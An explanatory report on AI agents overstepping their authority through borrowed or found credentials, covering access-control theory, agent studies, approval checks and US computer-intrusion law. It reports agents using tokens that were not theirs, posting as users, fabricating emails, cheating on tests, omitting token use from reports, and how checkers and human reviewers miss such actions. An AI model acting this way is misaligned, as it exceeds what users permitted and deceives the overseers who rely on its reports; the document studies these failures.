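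Even when the agent uses the employee's own chat login, posting information is a separate matter from reading it. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Muruaga adds that an agent can combine two permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company, into an outcome nobody would permit. If the team's channel includes a contractor from another firm, the agent's post might disclose something to him that the employee never thought about. Sharing one regional total is probably harmless, but sharing a customer list might not be.

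The agent should read the figure in the browser and then ask the employee to sign in to chat, which would take her perhaps half a minute.

### Hardy's compiler

The agent in this example has authority from several sources and has to work out which to use for each task. Computer scientists have known about this difficulty for decades. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

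Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler also collected statistics on which programming language features people used, and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information. One customer named the billing file. He did not have permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

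Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write the output to its own directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and programmers might have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. Hardy maintains that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff gave the compiler its licence.

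He concludes that the compiler acted for two parties and held some authority from each. It was supposed to use its own licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

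*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the problem to ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where doors open by magic for anyone deemed worthy. A program that can't identify the authority it is using can't connect that authority with a purpose, so it can't safely use it on someone else's behalf.

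Separate keys help only if the program uses them carefully. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its keys in a door until one works may still become a confused deputy. An agent that searches a computer for any token a service will accept is doing much the same. Miller and colleagues suggest labelling each key with its purpose on receipt, but this is impossible if keys "magically appear on the key ring" without the program's knowledge. An agent that finds a token in an old configuration file is in roughly that position, because it wasn't there when the token was stored and may have only the file's name to indicate what the token is for.

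The comparison only partly fits the GitHub case. As at Tymshare, one person's authority served another person's purpose. But Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated, and nobody manipulated the model. A clearer label would not have helped, since by Anthropic's account the model already knew that the token wasn't its user's.

### Handing over the authority with the task

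Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to supply, and knowing the file's name would not be enough to send output there.

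UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to do something similar on a modern operating system. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler can then write to that file without any general right to open files in its directory.

In the sales example, the employee's request would come with two capabilities, one to read a specific report and one to post in a specific channel. The agent would have no reason to look for a login. If it needed any other access, it would have to ask her, and she would learn that the task had grown. The company would still have to decide whether she may give an agent such capabilities at all, so they would satisfy the second test but not the third.

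People have long doubted that capabilities are practical, often because they think nobody can take them back. Miller and colleagues answer this objection with an example in which Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, where the names can stand for people or programs. Alice gives Bob access to a forwarder, which passes his messages to Carol. When Alice switches the forwarder off, neither Bob nor anyone he has shared his access with can use it to reach Carol.

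Another worry was that a computer would fill up with capabilities. Hardy reports that his systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, which record who may use each resource. He was not a neutral judge, since he was senior architect at Key Logic and helped build its capability-based operating system, KeyKOS. Rajani, Garg and Rezk support the more basic claim that capabilities are something new. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, they prove that capabilities differ fundamentally from access control systems, which contradicts the common belief that the two record the same information in different ways.

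Open-ended tasks make capabilities hard to choose in advance, just as they do OAuth scopes. Tymshare's customers knew where they wanted their output to go, but Zhou and Zhang write that an agent may discover a resource only after looking at some intermediate results. If the sales figure turned out to be in an accounting system, the employee's carefully chosen capability for the database report would be no use.

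An ordinary laptop also doesn't enforce the idea. If an agent receives two narrow capabilities but can still read every file on the machine, the capabilities add convenience without limiting its other access. Hardy noticed this kind of problem in systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms, and he thought that in some of them the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains.

Developers can still adopt the capability view as a rule of conduct. An agent that inherits its user's access would use the logins that came with the task and treat any other login as unavailable until someone offered it, even if it worked. But Muruaga warns that a model can ignore instructions in its prompt, and that they are no substitute for controls outside the model.

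### Does access to a machine include its logins?

The capability view requires somebody to grant each piece of authority. Many users would find this too strict, because they give an agent broad access to a computer so that they don't have to list every step. Someone who lends an assistant an unlocked laptop and asks him to find an invoice surely expects him to look in the mailbox open on the screen. Similarly, the request for a sales figure makes little sense unless the agent may use the database that holds it.

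Kerr's proposed rule offers some support for this. It treats access to a computer that requires authentication as unauthorised unless it is by "the authenticated user or his agent", and Kerr worries that tight restrictions on delegation would prevent useful work. But he meant "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another person, and it is unclear whether the word covers software. His rule also gives an agent the user's authority only for the task at hand.

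The opposing view is that leaving access open is not the same as granting it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is allowed to do with them. A company that forgets to change a former employee's password hasn't given him permission to log in. Users often don't know what is on their machines, and it is hard to see how they could have agreed to the use of a token they had forgotten. Jer Crane at PocketOS knew about his token but didn't know it could be used to delete storage.

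Anthropic built something close to this view into Claude Code's auto mode. The model that checks the agent's actions is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an order to fix it.

Applied strictly, though, this principle would rule out too much. The user in the sales example asked for a figure and never mentioned the browser, so opening it was also the agent's choice. Anthropic doesn't apply the principle that strictly, since auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without any check of this kind. Anyone who holds that available access isn't the same as permission still has to explain what a request implicitly permits.

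The GitHub case is fairly easy to decide. However much freedom the user had given the model, the user had no right to lend it another person's account. Even if the company controlled the internal system and had let the model work there, permission to work on a system doesn't include permission to act as any employee whose token happens to be on it. Anthropic reports nothing to suggest that anyone had given the model that broader permission, so the argument from implied permission fails here.

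The view that open access is granted access is more plausible in the Slack case, where the token was the user's own and the model's broad permissions were intentional. If the model had used her login only to read something, she might reasonably have said that she had given it broad permissions for that purpose. But it posted publicly under her name. People who ask an assistant for help generally expect it to look things up, but far fewer expect it to speak as them in front of their colleagues. Those who think that open access is not granted access can easily explain why Anthropic called the model's action irresponsible, but they have more trouble explaining what the broad permissions were for.

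A user who assigns a task seems to give implied permission to use the logins she would expect it to involve, provided they are hers to lend. That permission is weaker when other people will think she took the action herself, or when she can't easily undo it. By this standard, it is acceptable to use the employee's browser session but not the deployment key. The Slack message falls in between, and the model should have asked first.

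This standard is hard to apply mechanically. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode's check had let through, it found that the checking model had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. In one example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and an agent might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user never mentioned. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same mistake.

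### Using another login after a refusal

In the cases so far, no one had explicitly permitted or forbidden the agent's access, so it had to judge for itself. Sometimes, however, a service or a person first refuses the agent, and it then succeeds with a different login. Whether this is circumvention depends on what the refusal meant.

An expired session doesn't indicate whether the agent should have access, and there is nothing wrong with asking the user to log in again. An error caused by too narrow a scope is different, because someone may have chosen that scope to keep the agent out. If so, an agent that finds a more powerful token and uses it to get the same data has overridden that choice. The limit may also be accidental, as it may have been in the Confluence case.

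Kerr considers a similar problem when he asks whether someone whose account has been cancelled may open a new one. His answer depends on the objective signal that the ban sends. After one suspension for misconduct, a user may be free to start again and behave better, but repeated bans eventually make clear that he isn't welcome. An agent could interpret refusals similarly, by considering whether the service has rejected a particular login or the access itself.

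When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a product announcement from August 2026, likewise describes Claude as usually finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user. Continuing after a refusal is therefore not circumvention in itself. If auto mode stops the agent in the sales example from opening the customer database, the agent can respect the block by asking the employee to look up the figure herself, but it would defeat the block by reading the nightly copy with the deployment key. Zhou and Zhang argue that restrictions must keep their meaning when an agent moves from one interface to another. By that reasoning, the block on the database should also cover the copy.

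The service could have refused the other login, but accepting it doesn't show that anyone had a change of mind. A request with a different token can look like a request from a different person, so the service's operator may not have known that it came from the same agent. Kerr thinks that an owner's wish to exclude a visitor from a public website isn't enough to make the visit a trespass. His argument depends on the web being open to everyone by default, though, and he says that a login requirement reverses that default.

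Developers can also refuse access through an instruction, even when no credential is involved. In some of Anthropic's tests, the developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to work only through a graphical interface, parts of which were broken. The model sometimes ran its own code in the page or used interfaces that the developers had exposed by mistake. These workarounds bypassed a fault rather than an access control, but the developers had already ruled them out.

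Reusing a session after a refusal should count as circumvention if someone entitled to decide had refused exactly what the agent then obtained. It is still not an authentication bypass, because the service accepted a valid credential. The remedy also differs, because whoever set the restriction needs to extend it to the other logins, and the login page may have no flaw to fix.

Blame is a separate question from authorisation. Kerr observes that when authorisation depends on context, users often don't know the facts that determine it. He relies on the legal requirement of knowledge or intent to protect people who make honest mistakes. An agent that has seen only an error code may know just as little, but in most of the cases above it could have asked its user.

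## How often do agents overstep, and do approval checks catch it?

An agent that lacks access to something can stop and ask its user, or it can look for another way in. AI companies' published rules give it some discretion over which to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a Chain of Command that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers who build on the model and users conflict. Where a request leaves gaps, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

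Agents need some discretion, because one that asked about every file name would be useless. But that doesn't settle what an agent should do when it lacks a login. An agent that finds a working login may treat the choice of login as a detail, yet using it has a real-world side effect, since the service then records an action under somebody's name. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI is used. That principle favours asking, but it is too general to settle whether an agent may try the next access token in a file.

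Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic's expectations about logins are clearest in its criticism of particular incidents. It faults the agent in both the GitHub case and the search through configuration files for not asking the user first.

### Why an agent carries on regardless

Agents may overstep because developers reward models for finishing tasks, so the models learn to treat a missing login as one more obstacle. This explanation is common and plausible, but still conjecture. To test it, someone would have to train otherwise similar models with different rewards and compare what they do when a login fails, but the studies in this section all compare finished models.

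Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest a related cause in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. Safety training may have taught models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user authorised. If so, agents should overstep noticeably less when overstepping does damage. The researchers wrote two versions of 91 tasks, one where the forbidden action caused direct harm, such as a financial loss, and one where it caused none. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs of the harmful version and 20.8% of runs of the harmless one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it supports the idea only weakly because it is not statistically significant and only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed a clear gap.

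There is firmer evidence about when agents overstep, and one factor is the wording of the request. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of 76 coding tasks in Claude Code with three models. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

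Since nothing else changed, the wording must have caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain, because it shrank to 2.6 percentage points for the one combination the researchers checked in a larger set of tasks, where they also varied four other features. A test that states the boundary mainly measures whether an agent can follow a written limit, and people rarely write one when they ask for help with a chore.

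The software around the model matters even more, and a developer's choices about when an agent must pause can evidently outweigh what the model learned in training. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent product that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks and Claude Code about 70%, so asking first doesn't seem to have reduced the number of tasks completed, although the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

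Agents also overstep when no attacker is involved. In 87 pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared malicious instructions planted in the agent's environment with ordinary pressures. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. The ordinary pressures included a vague request, an approved route that takes more steps than an available shortcut, and a system that no longer works as its documentation describes. An agent whose login has expired faces much the same pressure when another token is available.

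Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the rate, which went from 19.3% to 19.1%. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, reports that models ask less often when acting than their own judgements suggest they should, so failure to recognise doubtful cases does not fully explain why agents overstep.

### What Anthropic measured in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 comes partly from monitoring about 10% of the model's coding actions during internal testing. Anthropic says the model occasionally gathered tokens, but it doesn't report how many actions it monitored or how many it flagged, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

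Sampling single actions may also be a poor way to detect this behaviour. A search for a token can take a dozen steps, most of which look like ordinary debugging. A monitor that examines one step in ten could miss the pattern unless it also has access to the surrounding steps, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether its monitor did.

The company also tested what models do when they get stuck. It altered tasks that a model performs by clicking and typing in a graphical interface, so that the intended solution was impossible. It then added a shortcut that the user obviously wouldn't want, such as using available credentials to get past a login page without asking anyone. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5.

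However, Opus 4.6 used other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. Unlike previous models, it did such things even when its instructions discouraged them, which Anthropic found concerning.

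The model was slightly better at leaving planted credentials and similar bait alone, but worse at reporting that it could not do the job. Credentials were only one kind of bait and Anthropic gives no separate figure for them, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to them. The tasks were also designed to be impossible, so they show what the model does when it gets stuck but not how often that happens in ordinary use, which users also need to know.

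Instructions had more effect on coding. Anthropic tested how often its models cheated on programming problems that had no honest solution, for instance by writing code to fit the tests. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of these problems with minimal instructions and on 23% when the prompt asked it to report an unreasonable task. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 55% and 35%. Cheating on a test differs from borrowing a login, but in both cases the agent faces a similar choice between reporting failure and finding a way round it. In another set of more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 with destructive commands. It behaved better in coding but was more overeager in graphical interfaces, so good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in the other.

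### Rates in outside tests

Zhang and colleagues built the broadest recent test of agents exceeding their authority from 44 documented cases. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions would overstep. In one case, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. They varied the cases to produce 286 tasks. The agent could complete every task without overstepping, but no technical barrier prevented it from overstepping.

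The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so a user can infer almost nothing from a finished job about whether the agent stayed within bounds. Some agents overstepped without finishing. For example, when a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace, it listed environment variables, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before running out of steps.

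Zhang and colleagues drew their tasks from known failures, and each task contains some pressure to overstep, so the rate of overstepping they measured describes tempting situations rather than ordinary work. It doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. However, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed other oversteps.

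Qu and colleagues found a wider spread in about 7,500 runs of 500 coding scenarios. Across 15 combinations of product and model, the rate of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, with an average of 10.8%. In one scenario, three of the four products were asked to tidy a directory and deleted the only copy of a company's production credentials. The scoring rules may overstate the rate somewhat. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with about three-quarters of the violations they flagged, though the disagreements all concerned one type of scenario.

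Studies also have to decide whether reading something without changing it counts as overstepping. Qu and colleagues count reading sensitive locations, such as the folder where a computer keeps its keys for logging in to other machines. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day, treats reading bank activity to help with a trip budget as overreach. An agent browsing through an open session may do nothing worse than this, and a test that checks only for damage would miss it.

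### One count of found credentials

None of these rates covers credentials alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, directly counts credential misuse in a small test. Dhuri gave three coding agents a job for which their token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment. A more powerful token was in a file they did not need for the job. He then checked a mock service's records to see whether it had received that token.

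Each agent attempted five such jobs under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file of rules, and with a file of similar length that had no relevant rules. The rules file contained the line "never use a credential you were not given for the task".

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Codex CLI | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
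| OpenCode with a DeepSeek model | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Agents sent a token they had found to the service in nine of the 45 runs. Only one of the three agents, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, did this, so the 20% average means little. Dhuri notes that he can't tell whether the software or the model was responsible. In three of the nine runs, the agent's final message did not mention the token, so only the service's records would have shown the user that it had been used. Claude Code twice reported that it had found a credential and had not used it.

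The rule seems to have helped OpenCode, but it did not stop every attempt. In one run with the rules file, the agent took an administrator's token from a backup file and sent it to a forbidden address, and a filter in front of the service blocked the request. Dhuri considers five runs per condition too few to prove that the rule works. No run was repeated, and he did all the scoring himself.

Written rules can also make agents perform worse. In a separate set of programming tasks, Codex CLI, when given a general version of the file, applied one line more strictly than the tasks called for, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

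Agents responded better to an explicit refusal. Dhuri also set up a service that rejected the agent's request, alongside an older route marked as not for use. Agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. The expired token was perhaps harder to interpret because it did not show that anyone objected to the access.

### People approve almost every prompt

Qu and colleagues disabled the products' permission gates, and Dhuri turned off permission prompts. In ordinary use, a coding agent can show the user a command and wait for approval before running it. Asking the user may reduce overstepping. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs in which they did not. The gap remained after adjustment for the model, the program, the reasoning effort and the field of work.

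This is only an association, since a cautious agent might both ask more often and overstep less. The researchers also used a language model as the user and told it exactly what to refuse. Unlike many human users, it replied promptly and was not distracted by boredom or other work.

In its first article on auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can scrutinise a proposal when it seems worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

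Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to measure how well people review commands. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

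Adding a human check after the automated one would have made almost no difference here. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both.

The result is striking, but Anthropic was testing its own product and published the figures when it made that product the default. The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake, so a developer who could lose a production database might read more carefully. The planted commands were also meant to look dangerous, whereas a command that uses a colleague's token can look exactly like one that uses the developer's own. The study does not show how often people or auto mode would notice the difference.

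Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

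These percentages don't apply to sessions in general, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. The difference may not come from auto mode, because users chose their own settings, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it graded, so readers cannot judge how much of the difference might be chance. None of the August figures separates credential use from other kinds of harm.

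### What the automated check misses

Auto mode's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to approve something. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, mainly because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the checker often can't determine where a detail in a command came from. This could be a serious handicap when the agent uses a credential it found, because the evidence of whose it is may be in a file withheld from the checker.

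The review has two stages. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, checks each action. The actions it flags go to a slower stage, which reasons about each case. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or the company had identified afterwards. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the slower stage raised the miss rate to 17%, which Anthropic accepted because it also cut false blocks to 0.4%.

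The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Even that range assumes the 52 are typical, and they can't include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were the misjudgements of consent described earlier. The company tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. This weakness directly affects checks on credential use. A checker can learn that force-pushing code is dangerous in almost any project, but whether an agent may use a particular token depends on what the token's owner agreed to.

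The miss rate varies widely with the kind of danger. It was 5.7% for 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, 11% for the planted commands in the tester study, and 17% for real overeager actions, the category in which Anthropic includes an agent using a credential it happened to find. The 17% figure comes from an earlier version of auto mode, and the August announcement does not include a newer one. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the checker with artificial cases, and reports that strengthening it in response reduced the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%.

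False blocks are harder to judge from the published data. Anthropic cites a denial in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 independent actions has roughly a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. The Gusto figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions are or which denials were right.

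Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement over running an agent with no permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. The tester study suggests that few people keep this up for long. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Checking effects as well as commands

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, tested six existing approval systems on 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking development request could lead to harm, such as a leaked credential or deleted data. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks ended in harm. These figures are not miss rates, because they also depend on how often the agent attempted something harmful. In 174 of the tasks, the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request. The rest involve planted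 instructions or requests that are themselves dangerous.

Auto mode was among the six, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a checking model from OpenAI and an agent model from Z.ai, so their results are weak evidence about the product Anthropic's customers use. They also compared the six with their own system, Caper, which had the lowest rate of harm at 6.7%.

The proposed explanation for the difference is still persuasive. Most approval systems judge the text of a command, but the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports its effects to a checking model. If the model approves, the changes stand. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. On a second set of tasks, built so that the text of a command did not reveal the harm, Caper had a harm rate of 7.8%, against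 at least 35.3% for the existing systems. It wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

Caper's report lists any protected credential files that were read, so its checker could detect that an agent had opened a token even if the command never mentioned one. The checker would still have to infer from the user's request and the rest of the session whether the token's owner had agreed.

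## When does the law treat an agent's access as unauthorised?

Whether access breaks a computer intrusion law depends largely on permission, but a court also has to decide whose permission counted and what the accused knew. The answers vary by country, and in the United States they may depend on which computer sends the agent's requests.

### Two phrases in an American statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main American law against hacking. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. The offence covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and people can sue if they suffer certain kinds of harm, most often losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

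The Act doesn't define "without authorization". Courts usually take it to mean without permission, which leaves open who has to give the permission. The Act does define "exceeds authorized access", as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The first phrase therefore applies mainly to outsiders, and the second to people with some right to use the system.

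The Supreme Court interpreted "exceeds authorized access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a law enforcement database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. He used his own valid credentials, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access.

The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, and much of the argument was about the word "so". The government argued that it covered the circumstances of the search, so an officer entitled to a record for police work was not entitled to it for a bribe. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, thought it referred only to the method just mentioned in the definition, using a computer that one has permission to use. Van Buren was entitled to obtain the record that way, so his reason for doing it didn't matter.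 Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. She also noted that the government's reading would make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer against company policy. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet, who may park a car but may not take it for a joyride.

An agent that uses its owner's login for something outside its task is rather like the valet in Justice Thomas's dissent. After *Van Buren*, this is probably not a CFAA offence in itself if the user could have opened the same records. However, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorised or whether contracts and written policies can too. That leaves the status of the deployment key in the earlier sales example unclear, because the key opens the copy of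 the database but the company issued it for publishing software.

### A password lent by an employee

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a borrowed login in *United States v. Nosal* (2016). David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, to set up a competitor. Two colleagues who joined him lost their logins when they left. They then took information from the firm's candidate database using a password lent by Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there. Nosal never logged in himself, but a jury convicted him as an accomplice.

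The court upheld the convictions two to one. Judge McKeown wrote for the majority that Korn/Ferry decided who could use its computers and had withdrawn its permission from the former employees, and that the assistant had no power to let them back in. Judge Reinhardt dissented, warning that this reasoning could criminalise ordinary password sharing. In 2012, in the same prosecution, the Ninth Circuit had rejected charges over employees who used their own valid logins to take data against company policy, much as the Supreme Court later did in *Van Buren*.

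*Nosal* establishes that using a valid credential with its holder's consent can still be access "without authorization". But the firm had specifically revoked the access of the people who borrowed the password, so the court didn't have to decide what happens when a current employee borrows a colleague's login for work she is already allowed to do, which is the more likely situation with an agent.

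### A service that objects

A week later, the Ninth Circuit decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, whose facts are closer to the situation of a company that sells an agent. Power ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. In a December 2008 promotion, Facebook users clicked a button to let Power send invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

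The court accepted that Power could reasonably have believed at first that the users' consent was enough. After the letter, it needed Facebook's permission too. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's key and permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box, but turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out and ban him, and the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to come back.

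However, the court said that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. Power was liable because it continued to access the site after being told explicitly, by letter, that it no longer had permission.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's signed-in Amazon account, a typical case of session reuse. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then communicates with Amazon.

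Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, text that identifies software to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity got round it within 24 hours. On October 31, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites.

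Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on November 4, 2025, claiming violations of the CFAA and a similar state law, the California Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. In the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon argued that it made no difference that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick".

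Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their devices and never reached its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also argued that customers were entitled to choose their AI tools. It said Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor and objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon may well have had that motive, but it wouldn't determine whether Perplexity had permission.

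On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had collected there. She relied on *Power Ventures*, which no court had previously applied to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that Amazon's letters to Perplexity supported her conclusion.

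The injunction was in effect only briefly, if at all. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal. Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. In a joint brief with the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ACLU (2026) argued that liability for automated tools of this kind would deter public-interest journalists and researchers. Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that one judge at the June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old fraud law to AI.

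### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider agentic AI under the CFAA. The court based its decision on the meaning of "access" and largely did not address authorisation. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Every request to Amazon came from the user's browser rather than Perplexity's servers, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, though with Perplexity's help.

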